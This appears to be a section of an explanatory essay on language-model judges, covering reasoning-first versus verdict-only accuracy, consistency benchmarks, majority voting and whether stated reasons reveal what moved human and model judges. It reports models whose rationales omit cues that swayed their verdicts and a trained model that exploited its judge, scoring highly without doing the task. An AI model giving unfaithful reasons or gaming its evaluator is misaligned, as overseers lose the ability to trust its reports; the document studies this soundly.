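| Non-thinking, repeated verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3× |
| Non-thinking, seven solved examples | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Non-thinking, rubric | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| Non-thinking, reference answer | 85.3% | 1.4× |
| Thinking | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Thinking raised the judge's accuracy by 10.5 points and used less than twice the computation. The gain came mostly from two categories, hard chat, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 78.8%, and reasoning, where it rose from 77.1% to 96.1%. On ordinary chat, accuracy rose only from 95.1% to 96.1%.

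Jayarao and colleagues also compared the two modes pair by pair. On the hard chat pairs, thinking changed 22.5% of the verdicts from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, so the judge lost about one correct verdict for every six it gained. On the reasoning pairs, the figures were 16.6% and 1.7%.

Reasoning first helps only if the model can produce useful rationales. Thinking raised the 0.6-billion-parameter judge's score on reasoning by almost 19 points, but its score on hard chat rose only from 44.5% to 46.6%, which is worse than chance. About 7% of its thinking-mode outputs on hard chat had no verdict in the required format, which may account for part of the shortfall. On safety, thinking made almost no difference to the two smaller judges. The largest judge gained 3.5 points from thinking and 11 points from a rubric that described a good refusal. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that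 safety verdicts mostly depend on applying a specific policy, which a model that reasons freely may not know.

The non-thinking judge wrote more than a bare verdict. According to the study's estimates, the 4-billion-parameter judge spent between 18% and 30% as much computation on writing its output as on reading the prompt, and a single letter would have taken almost none. Thinking multiplied the computation spent on writing by roughly four to seven. The 10.5 points therefore measure the gain from long reasoning over a shorter output, and the gain over a bare verdict could be larger or smaller.

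### Resistance to irrelevant cues

The same study ran cue tests on 1,000 pairs. It swapped the order of the answers, added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them, attributed an answer to a famous model or a human expert, mentioned the author's demographic group, or inserted a sentence about volunteering at an animal shelter. A separate test padded the worse answer with redundant text. The study measured how often the verdict stayed the same.

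Averaged over the six cues, the 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict about 85% of the time without thinking and 91% with thinking. Padding changed the verdict most often in both modes, and the judge kept its verdict only 73.9% of the time without thinking and 83.5% with it. When the order was swapped, the judge kept its verdict 83.4% and 91.3% of the time, respectively.

Some of this improvement probably comes from accuracy. A cue is most likely to change a verdict when the judge is nearly undecided, which happens less often when the judge can tell which answer is right. The non-thinking judge's outputs would also have varied a little between runs without any cue. But when the cue was the author's supposed identity, consistency on hard chat fell slightly with thinking, from 85.7% to 83.7%.

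The study also tested a sample of a multilingual version of the benchmark. Thinking raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%, with gains in all 23 language versions. In simplified Chinese, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 96.3% to 85.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose by almost 19 points. The sample was a fifth of the benchmark, so results for a single language and category are rough.

### Consistency without an answer key

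RewardBench requires someone to label the better answer in advance. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues published SAGE, a test that needs no labels because it checks whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with each other. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers to a question in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question.

SAGE measures the share of pairs on which the two orders lead to conflicting verdicts. It also measures the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the six answers to form a coherent ranking. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, has no coherent ranking. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from one capable model, so the differences between them are small.

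The main experiment gave thirteen models the reasons-first prompt. A follow-up told the same models to output only the verdict. The table gives the share of conflicting pairs for six of these models.

| Judge | Easy, reasons first | Easy, verdict only | Hard, reasons first | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
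| DeepSeek V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

On the easy questions, ten of the thirteen models became less consistent without reasons. On the hard questions, seven became less consistent and six held steady or improved. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the reasoning on hard comparisons, while some of the strongest can do without it. The results fit this pattern only loosely. GPT-4o mini was one of the least consistent judges on the hard questions, yet it became much more consistent without reasons, and the small Qwen 3 4B hardly changed.

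The formula gives one possible reason why explanations can reduce consistency. When two answers are almost equally good, many rationales are plausible, and the verdict depends on which one the model writes. For example, it might write about tone and prefer A on one run, then write about completeness and prefer B on the next. Feng and colleagues describe a similar effect they call situational preference, in which the judge's criteria shift with the answers it is comparing.

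Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before its visible output begins, so telling it to skip the explanation probably removed only the part a reader would see. Its steady results therefore don't show that a strong model can judge well without reasoning.

SAGE shares a weakness with cue tests, since a judge that calls every pair a tie would get a perfect score on both. Feng and colleagues find that models with more self-contradictions also make more errors on a labelled benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.89 across the thirteen models). That supports using SAGE to choose between models, but it doesn't show that a prompt change that makes one model more consistent also makes it more accurate, which is what we would need to know about DeepSeek V3.

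The same paper includes two judges called JudgeLRM, which were built on older Qwen models and trained to reason before judging. On the hard questions, the 7-billion-parameter version gave contradictory judgments on 64.3% of pairs, down from 81.5% for the model it was built on. For the 3-billion version, the rate rose from 68.7% to 75.7%. M-Prometheus, a family of judges trained on examples of written assessments, improved more on the same two starting models, reaching 52.8% and 49.0%. Training a judge to reason therefore doesn't always make it more consistent, at least at this size.

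### What changes with current models

The Qwen 3 judges were small, and most of the SAGE models are now at least a generation old. The few results on newer models show smaller effects. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared low and default reasoning effort in judges including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy was 96.4% with low effort and 96.5% with default effort. On the ambiguous cases, where accuracy had much more room to improve, it was 64.5% with low effort and 64.2% with default effort.

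Feng and colleagues found that the consistency of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, improved when they raised its reasoning setting from low to high, but they call the gain minor. The model still reasons at the low setting, so this comparison measures the value of additional reasoning, not of reasoning at all. The small gain would be consistent with most of the benefit coming from the first few sentences of reasoning.

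Reasoning also leaves some errors uncorrected. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much models rely on sources with untrustworthy contents, with thinking switched on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 32B. In both modes, sources with impossible statistics influenced the models almost exactly as much as sources with valid ones, though the models did discount sources whose methods were plainly bogus. A peer reviewer who behaved this way would reject a paper with an absurd method but accept one with impossible percentages.

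Reasoning first barely changes the model's verdict here, because few of the rationales contain the check that matters. A longer chain of thought doesn't help if it never recomputes the numbers. Even a useful observation may not be enough. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that judges overrode evidence they had just listed.

### Essays, advice and other work with no right answer

Most of the strongest evidence that reasoning helps comes from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. People show a similar pattern, as giving reasons improved their estimates of the length of the Amazon but worsened their judgments of advertisements. Peer reviews and legal opinions often concern questions whose answers are harder to check.

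Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had language models judge whether answers to open-ended medical and scientific questions met a criterion. The judge wrote a critique before its verdict, after it, or not at all. The judges were the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

Verdict-first judging had the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, where accuracy means agreement with the majority vote of three stronger models. Compared with critique-first judges, verdict-first judges correctly accepted more answers that met the criterion, but also wrongly accepted more that didn't. Judges that wrote the critique first were thus more likely to reject an answer, much as a reviewer's written criticisms might come to seem more convincing than the praise.

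Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train other models by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. They trained two small models on each judge's scores and had a stronger model grade them on four test sets, which gave 16 comparisons. Verdict-first judges produced the best trained model in 12 of them. With the small judge, the difference could be large. One model scored 0.346 on a science test after training with verdict-first judgments and 0.302 with critique-first ones. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, scores for the two orders were within 0.02 of each other on every test.

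Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor the verdict of a less capable judge. The invented arithmetic example, in which only 20% of the rationales catch the slip, works the same way. Another possible reason order mattered less for GPT-OSS-20B is that it belongs to a family of models that reason before their visible output, so its verdict may have followed some reasoning in every format.

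One result is harder to explain. In all eight comparisons with the small judge, training on verdicts written before a critique did at least as well as training on verdicts given without one. The critique came too late to affect those verdicts, and it wasn't used in training. Either the request for a critique changed the judge's verdicts, or the differences, several of which are tiny, are due to chance.

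In seven of eight settings, the critique also supported the verdict more often when the model wrote it after the verdict. This is to be expected from a model justifying a verdict it has already given, and this agreement is poor evidence that the verdict was sound.

Liu and colleagues found a more favorable result for reasoning, also on open-ended work. They trained Qwen 3 judges to reproduce the scores, from 0 to 9, of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the standard of truth. Some judges learned to give the score directly and others learned to reason first. Before this training, reasoning judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b more closely than non-reasoning judges at every size except the smallest, which often skipped its thinking. After training, the gap was much smaller.

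The difference reappeared when the judges trained other models. With a non-reasoning judge, the trained model's scores from that judge kept rising while its scores from the standard began to fall, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. A model trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored much better on the standard than one trained with a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge. A judge can therefore do almost as well as another on a fixed set of examples and still be far easier to exploit.

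However, the models trained under the reasoning judges had learned to write in a way that earned high scores without doing the task. This writing also got high marks from gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. One small model used it to win about 90% of its comparisons with a much stronger model on a creative-writing benchmark. The reasoning judges had learned partly by copying gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found this access essential to the judges' success. A judge that copies the standard's reasoning will tend to miss the same flaws, and measuring its agreement with the standard can't reveal them.

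*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared instant and thinking modes in five leading models on moral questions. Agreement between the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was almost the same in both modes (0.78 and 0.79). On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed most, alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with thinking, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Thinking also made three of the five models less sensitive to the demographic details of the people in the scenario and made none more sensitive. The average amount of thinking ranged from 33 tokens for the Claude model to 2,639 for Qwen 3.5, so thinking mode was not the same treatment for every model.

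### Is it cheaper to ask three times?

A verdict without reasoning takes little compute, so a developer could ask for several and take the majority instead of asking for reasoning. Suppose each verdict is right 70% of the time and the verdicts are independent. A majority of three is right when all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441). It is therefore right 78.4% of the time, 8.4 points more than a single verdict.

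If a judge's accuracy is p, taking the majority of three independent verdicts changes it by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The change is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. For example, a judge that is right on 40% of some type of case will be right on only 35.2% of them after a majority vote.

But the 70% is an average over different pairs, and the verdicts are not independent across them. Out of 100 pairs, a judge might always get 60 right, always get 20 wrong, and get the remaining 20 right half the time, for an average accuracy of 70%. Taking the majority of three verdicts doesn't help, because the verdicts vary only on the last 20 pairs, where the majority is still right half the time. Accuracy stays at 70%, with three times the computation.

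If the verdicts of the non-thinking 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge had been independent, a majority of three would have raised its average accuracy from 79.1% to about 86%. Combining repeated verdicts, which took three times the computation, raised it only to 80.0%. On the reasoning category, independent verdicts would have given 86.6%, but the combined verdicts reached 77.8%. Thinking reached 96.1% there, because it can change the judge's verdict on a pair as well as make that verdict more consistent.

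Feng and colleagues provide a clue about why. When they showed a judge the same pair of answers 20 times in the same order, they could certify that a new verdict would match the judge's most common verdict at least 97% of the time. But when they swapped the order of the answers, one of their judges, Qwen 3 4B, gave inconsistent verdicts on 44.4% of 1,120 pairs. Three verdicts in the same order would mostly repeat the same position bias. A developer who collects two verdicts would learn more by getting one in each order.

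Newer studies find the same thing in other settings. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 of 300 claims, or 62%. The study's five readings all agreed on 200 claims, whereas five independent verdicts with that accuracy would all agree on at most about 30.

*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) separates random errors from bias shared across calls. A model decided whether to approve requests after seeing similar past cases, a random quarter of which had their recorded outcomes reversed by the experimenters. On borderline requests, the wrong records shifted the model's decisions by 18.3 percentage points. Taking the majority of four calls reduced this shift only to 17.6 points, though it raised accuracy from 94.7% to 97.7% on requests whose answers followed from the rules. Instructing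 the model to re-derive the decision reduced the shift more, to 10.8 points with one call, and raised accuracy on the rule-based requests to 97.0%.

Using different models may not solve the problem, because they can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language-model judges on 84 cases in which a specialized scoring model was confidently wrong. The median of the three gave the same wrong answer in 82 to 84 of the cases. Some of these may not be errors, since a label may itself be wrong when four models agree against it. Feng and colleagues also found that a panel of three strong models helped little on hard comparisons. The panel contradicted itself on 24.5% of pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member.

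## Do stated reasons show what moved the judge?

To test whether judges' stated reasons show what moved them, an experimenter can run a cue test, which varies an irrelevant detail, and then read the reasons. If the detail changes the verdicts, faithful judges would mention it. Researchers have run this test on US federal judges and on language-model judges.

### One appeal, two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the UN court for war crimes committed there in the 1990s. The case closely followed a real one. An army's most senior general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, knowing that it was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting the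 group's crimes and sentenced him to 27 years.

Both sides agreed on the facts, and they agreed that the general had to go free if the law requires such aid to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. The judges only had to decide whether the law requires this. They could read the two sides' arguments, the agreed facts, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and one earlier decision on a tablet. They knew from the start that they would have to write a short summary of their reasons at the end.

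Spamann and Klöhn randomly varied the earlier decision and the defendant. One version of the earlier decision mentioned specific direction in its definition of aiding and abetting, which helped the defendant. The other rejected specific direction as a requirement, which helped the prosecution. Neither was binding, because each concerned a different kind of case and because the passage on specific direction was arguably dicta, meaning remarks the court had not needed to decide the case.

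Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret at the bloodshed and later became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had mocked the tribunal and told it that his "only regret about the war is that too few of Serbia's enemies died". A defendant's attitude after the war may affect his sentence, but it is irrelevant to whether he committed a crime during the war.

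The study's *Online Appendix* lists every judge's verdict alongside the reasons. The table counts the judges who upheld the conviction.

| Defendant | Precedent helps the defendant | Precedent helps the prosecution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Total | 9 of 14 (64%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 20 of 32 (63%) |

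Conviction rates differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants and by only 3 points between the two precedents. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

Sympathy may not fully explain why the judges treated the two defendants differently. Changing the general's nationality meant changing the places too, so Vuković's case involved the siege of Sarajevo and Horvat's involved Mostar. A judge who remembered the news from Sarajevo might have found the prosecution's case more vivid. The written arguments also differed, since the prosecution closed by attacking Vuković's attitude and the defense closed by describing Horvat's regret. The experiment shows that at least one of these differences influenced the judges, and none of them bears on what aiding and abetting requires.

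### What the judges wrote

Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' reasons did not mention the defendant's characteristics. The appendix contains one small exception, in which a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

Many of the judges wrote about the precedent instead. According to the appendix's coding, 20 of the 32 mentioned it, and ten of those followed it. The judges in Vuković's case tended to follow the precedent only when it supported conviction. All five who mentioned the prosecution's precedent followed it, while five of the six who mentioned the defense's precedent set it aside. One of the judges who set it aside called the passage on specific direction "dicta, not necessary to the decision". Another judge, who had the prosecution's precedent, conceded that it was dicta too, but wrote that it "should be transformed into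 decisional law".

Either argument would be respectable in a real opinion. Someone who read only these reasons would conclude that the precedent had guided many of the judges, yet judges upheld the conviction about equally often whichever precedent they had. More charitably, most of these judges may have thought that the statute plainly covered the general and cited the precedent only to support that view or to answer an objection to it. That reading fits how they treated the precedent, but it doesn't explain why judges were much more willing to find that the statute covered Vuković than Horvat.

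We can also estimate how many judges the defendant's identity influenced. If 87% upheld Vuković's conviction and only 41% upheld Horvat's, then about half of the 13 judges who upheld Vuković's would have decided the other way if they had been assigned Horvat's case, assuming that nobody was harsher on Horvat. We can't identify those six or seven judges from their stated reasons. The judges themselves might not know, since a judge can sincerely believe that the statute decided the case when the defendant's speech to the tribunal changed the outcome. We also can't tell from the experiment whether a judge hid a reason or was unaware of it.

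The reasons did help identify three verdicts that the appendix treats as probable data-entry errors, because the judges' reasons argue for the opposite verdict. With these corrected, 9 of 17 judges upheld Horvat's conviction and 14 of 15 upheld Vuković's, which reduces the gap to 40 percentage points. The corrected figures also show that judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent favored the defense (79%) than when it favored the prosecution (67%), the opposite of the expected direction.

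One judge who upheld Horvat's conviction was unusually candid about the reasons. The judge said that there had been too little time to study the law, so the trial court deserved deference, and that the outcome "could have been completely different" with the normal time for review. A court would be unlikely to publish that explanation, but it may be one of the more faithful ones in the appendix.

### Larger experiments with judges

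A sample of 32 is small, and small experiments that find a large effect tend to overestimate it. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues extended the experiment to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020), whose final version is *Judges in the Lab* (2021). Outside the United States, they added a third, much stronger precedent, which was the tribunal's real decision overturning the conviction on the same facts, disguised with new names.

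Overall, 81% of the judges upheld the conviction. They upheld it 9 percentage points more often for the unsympathetic defendant than for the sympathetic one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Compared with judges given the precedent for the prosecution, judges were 6 points less likely to uphold when given the stronger precedent for the defendant and 5 points less likely when given the weaker one. Chance alone could easily explain either difference.

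The 299 judges in the larger study include 29 of the American judges from the first experiment, so it is not an independent replication. Those 29 are about a tenth of the sample, so a gap of about 40 points among them would account for about 4 of the 9 points overall. The effect in the other six countries was therefore probably smaller than 9 points. The sympathy effect that the American judges left out of their reasons may be real but much weaker than the first experiment suggested.

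The larger sample allows another test of faithfulness. If citing a precedent shows that it mattered, the precedent should have influenced the judges who cited it more than those who didn't. Among judges who mentioned it, the two gaps were 11 and 10 points, about twice as large as in the whole sample, but chance could still explain them. A citation may carry a little information about what moved the judge, but it's poor evidence in any single case.

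*Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. It found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions and at best weak evidence that the law did. This makes hidden sympathy look less common, but it doesn't show that judges' stated reasons are the ones that moved them. If the judges cited the law and the law had little effect on their verdicts, their decisions came from something else, such as each judge's own sense of who was at fault.

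Chinese judges in one study often left precedent out of their stated reasons, even though it affected their decisions. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, apart from a small set of official Guiding Cases, and most Chinese judges say in surveys that precedent plays at most a marginal role in their decisions. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) reports how 48 Chinese judges decided the same appeal. Of the judges who received the strongest precedent for the defendant, 60% overturned the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those who received the other two precedents. The judges spent 13% of their time on the precedent and 4% on statutes, and 68% opened the precedent first, but only 29% of the judges mentioned it in their reasons.

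Only about ten of these judges received the strongest precedent, because the design gave it to half as many people as the others. China is also one of seven countries in the study, which makes an effect there more likely to be a fluke. If the result holds, though, self-deception is unlikely to explain the omission, because a judge who has just spent several minutes reading a precedent knows about it. The judge leaves it out because Chinese opinions don't cite precedents.

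The American judges cited a factor that had no visible effect on their verdicts, while most of the Chinese judges left out one that apparently had a large effect. Both groups gave the reasons that their profession accepts. Spamann and colleagues similarly say of opinions in general that judges have to project a certain image to keep their legitimacy, and that this image may differ between countries, but that what drives their decisions "is a different matter".

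### Language-model judges and irrelevant labels

Researchers can run the same cue test on a language-model judge thousands of times. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The prompt gave each text a false label, such as a date of 2025 or 1950. Neither model ever mentioned the labels in its reasons. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and six kinds of label: the text's source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown), its date, and the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The models judged 100 pairs of Reddit answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories.

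Each pair goes to the judge twice, with the labels swapped the second time. The study defines two measures:

- **Verdict shift rate:** the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped.
- **Cue acknowledgment rate:** the share of rationales that explicitly refer to the label.

The figures reported for the first measure don't quite match its definition. They are differences between two selection rates:

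shift = P(first text chosen | first labelled 2025, second labelled 1950) − P(first text chosen | first labelled 1950, second labelled 2025)

GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it carried the 2025 label and 42% of the time when it carried the 1950 label. This 30-point shift is a net figure. If 40 verdicts out of 100 moved toward the newer label and 10 moved toward the older one, the shift would be 30 points even though 50 verdicts had changed. The reported shifts can therefore understate how often a label changed a verdict, but they cannot overstate it.

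The table gives some of the results. A positive shift favors the text labelled as newer, or as written by an educated, Black or male author.

| Judge | Texts | Label | Shift (points) | Rationales mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answers | Date | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Answers | Date | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Answers | Date | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen 3 235B | Answers | Date | 32 | 57% |
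| Qwen 3 235B | Stories | Date | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | Date | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | Stories | Author's education | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen 3 235B | Answers | Author's ethnicity | −3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o | Stories | Author's gender | −2 | 0% |

GPT-4o clearly gave unfaithful reasons. The date label changed its verdict on at least 30 of the 100 pairs of answers, but the model never mentioned the date in its 200 rationales. In the earlier study, its rationales instead praised qualities such as clarity and completeness.

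The title of the later study is too strong, because Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 often mentioned the date when they judged factual answers. The date influenced them about as much as it influenced GPT-4o and Llama 3. A reader of Qwen 3's rationales would have found the bias, which makes those rationales more useful than GPT-4o's even though the verdicts were no better. But when Qwen 3 judged stories, it mentioned the date in only 5% of its rationales, and the date still shifted its verdicts almost as much. A developer who had checked Qwen 3 on factual answers and concluded that its rationales disclosed its biases would have been wrong about stories.

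The ethnicity row has the opposite problem. Qwen 3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in nearly half its rationales for answers, yet the label had almost no net effect on which answer it chose. The acknowledgment rate counts any reference to the label, even an incidental one or a statement that the label doesn't matter. A faithful judge would mention a label whenever it affected the verdict, so the rate is informative only alongside the shift for the same label. GPT-4o's rate was zero for both dates and gender, but this is a bad sign only for dates, because gender hardly shifted its verdicts.

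On average, the labels moved verdicts by 23 points for stories and 18 points for answers, but the models mentioned the labels in only about 2% of rationales for stories and 10% for answers. The labels may have had a larger effect on stories because a judge has less to go on when choosing between two stories.

A date may be relevant, since an explanation from 1950 might be out of date. That is a fair defense of the verdicts on factual answers and a weaker one of the verdicts on stories. But it does not justify leaving the date out of the rationales, because a judge with a good reason to distrust a 1950 explanation should state that reason.

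### When the verdict comes first

In these studies, the judges gave their verdict before their reason. The prompt required two fields, the number of the better response and then "a brief explanation of why this response is better". Marioriyad and colleagues sometimes call these reasons a chain of thought, but the judges wrote them after the answer, so they cannot have led to it. The experiments show that a rationale written after a verdict can omit what caused the verdict. They don't test judges that reason first.

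Six of the seven models wrote their reasons without a separate thinking stage, as far as the two papers report. Gemini 2.5 Flash can do hidden reasoning before it answers, and the earlier paper doesn't mention whether that feature was on. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so we can infer little about current models from the exact rates. The two studies come from the same group, use the same prompt, and include identical figures for GPT-4o, so the second extends the first and is not an independent check.

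If the model reasoned first, its rationale would help cause the verdict, but the rationale might still not mention every cause. In the formula for reasons-first judging, the verdict depends on the rationale r, and the probability of each rationale depends on the prompt x, which includes the label. The label can therefore influence the verdict by changing which rationale the model writes, even if that rationale never mentions the label.

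Suppose a language-model judge compares answers A and B, and its rationales never mention the date label on A. It praises A's completeness in 70% of its rationales when A is labelled 2025 and in 40% when A is labelled 1950. In the rest, it praises B. Under either label, 90% of the time it then picks the answer it praised. It therefore chooses A with probability 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66 under the 2025 label and 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.42 under the 1950 label, so the label changes the probability by 24 percentage points. Completeness is an operative reason for the verdict, because the judge would usually have chosen differently if it had praised B. But someone who read only the rationale would not learn that the label affected whether the judge praised A as complete.

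Work on reasoning models suggests that their stated reasons can omit what influenced their answers. Marioriyad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others, in which models wrote out plausible steps toward answers that the experimenters had biased them to give, without mentioning the bias. They also cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others, who put the answer to a question in the prompt as a hint. Models trained to reason often used the hint but rarely mentioned it in their chains of thought.

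### GPT-4o decides the same appeal

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, again varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy didn't. They tried several ways of prompting the model to decide more like a human judge, but none worked, and they conclude that it is "a formalist judge, not a human judge".

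*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared 31 of the federal judges with 91 students at elite US law schools who had decided the same case. The students' decisions were strongly associated with the precedent but not with sympathy, the reverse of the result for judges. The two groups also read the documents in different patterns and wrote different reasons.

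If a judge's verdict follows the precedent and its opinion cites the precedent, the opinion gives a reason that affected the verdict. On this appeal, GPT-4o and the students would therefore find it easier than the federal judges to give faithful reasons, because sympathy hadn't affected their verdicts and they had no need to disclose it. GPT-4o may have seen the tribunal's real decisions in training, since they are public, but that wouldn't explain why its verdict changed with the precedent it was given.

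GPT-4o's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its judgment. It preferred answers labelled 2025 by 30 points and never mentioned the date. Posner and Saran's result does not rule out such omissions, because they tested only one irrelevant detail in one case.

Following the law more strictly does not always make a verdict better. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner says that in a later experiment on which state's law should govern a dispute, models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made errors. But he points out that students apply the law in the same rigid way and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Experienced judges may bend rules for good reasons as well as bad ones. If they do, they have more reasons that their opinions could leave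 out.

### Justifying a verdict and explaining it

A lawyer could reply that the experiments test opinions against the wrong standard. On this view, an opinion exists to show why a ruling is legally right. It doesn't have to explain what caused the judge to reach that ruling, any more than a mathematical proof has to describe how the mathematician came to believe the theorem. Vuković's lawyers can challenge the claim that aiding and abetting doesn't require specific direction. If the claim is good law, it supports the conviction whether or not the judge disliked the defendant.

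The reply also applies to much of the language-model judges' behavior. The prompt asked them why the chosen response was better, not what had influenced the choice, so a reason such as clarity or completeness answers the question. Likewise, a reviewer who favors a paper because of a famous name on it can still write an accurate account of its strengths, which an editor can check against the paper.

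This defense works for a single opinion, but a legal justification applies to every case with the same relevant facts. If the law doesn't require specific direction, then Horvat is as guilty as Vuković, because the agreed facts about their aid were the same. Twenty judges upheld the conviction and 12 overturned it, so if the legal question has a right answer, at least 12 of the 32 verdicts were wrong. If the statute leaves the question open, the judges were free to choose and chose differently for the two men. Each opinion can be sound by itself while the opinions together treat like cases differently, and nobody could discover this by reading only one of them.

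In a close case, a competent judge can write a respectable opinion for either side, so a good justification is weak evidence of why the judge chose that side. In an easy case, only one outcome has a decent legal argument behind it, so anything other than the law is less likely to determine the verdict. Spamann and Klöhn chose a close case, an appeal on which the tribunal's own judges had disagreed, so that participants would have an open mind.

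Readers who want to predict or correct a judge's decisions also need to know what moved the judge, and a justification may not show that. A lawyer advising the next general wants to predict what the court will do. If the court was swayed by the last defendant's likeability and its opinion leaves that out, the opinion will mislead her when her client is less likeable. A developer who reads that a judge model prefers "more complete" answers may spend a week rewriting the instructions on completeness, while the model goes on favoring answers that look recent.

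Asking judges for fuller or more honest reasons would help only if they knew what moved them and were free to say it. The Chinese judges probably knew but weren't free to say, while the American judges may not have known. A model that writes its reason after its verdict has no reliable way to identify what caused the verdict. A cue test doesn't depend on the judge's self-knowledge, but it needs many verdicts on the same work, which a developer can get easily and a court can't get at all.

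If people suspect that a cue sways a judge, they can often remove it before the judge decides. A developer can delete dates and authors' names from a prompt, and a journal can hide authors' names from its reviewers. A court could admit evidence of remorse only at sentencing, keeping it out of the arguments on guilt. These measures don't depend on the judge's stated reasons being faithful, but someone has to think of the cue first.

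## Free comments, set questions and evidence recorded first

In the experiments so far, judges mostly gave their reasons in whatever form they liked. An institution can also prescribe the form. Suppose a reviewer is assessing a drug trial in which a third of the patients dropped out. Four forms are common:

- **Free comment.** The reviewer writes whatever seems important, which may or may not include the dropouts.
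- **Answers to set questions.** The journal asks, for example, whether the data support the conclusions, and the reviewer has to answer.
- **Scores by criterion.** The reviewer gives 2 out of 5 for methods and 4 for writing, and then either weighs these up or leaves that to a fixed rule.
- **Evidence recorded first.** The reviewer copies out the sentence that reports the dropouts, and can give a score only after the quotations are final.

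A stricter form makes it harder for the judge to skip a point, so it should produce a more complete text, but it may not change the verdict.

### When a review's text and score disagree

Most reviewers write free comments and add a score, and the two don't always match. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) measured this by using each separately to predict whether papers were accepted. Models given only the scores were right 91% of the time, and models given only the text about 81%. At a conference that accepts three papers in ten, always predicting rejection would be right 70% of the time, so the text improves on that guess by about half as much as the scores do.

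The paper's explanation is that reviewers phrase criticism so politely that a rejection can read like mild approval. But committees also look at the scores when they decide, so scores would predict decisions better even if every reviewer wrote bluntly.

Some mismatches between a review's text and its score come from record-keeping. A reviewer may raise the score after the authors reply but leave the text unchanged, and some datasets keep only the later score. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) tested four models that predict a review's score from its text. Three of them appeared more accurate when measured against the later score, even though the text was written to go with the original one. The best-performing model also changed depending on which score was used.

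Other parts of the review form match the written comments more closely. *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?* (2025) found that reviewers who rated themselves more confident wrote more negative comments and paid more attention to soundness relative to clarity.

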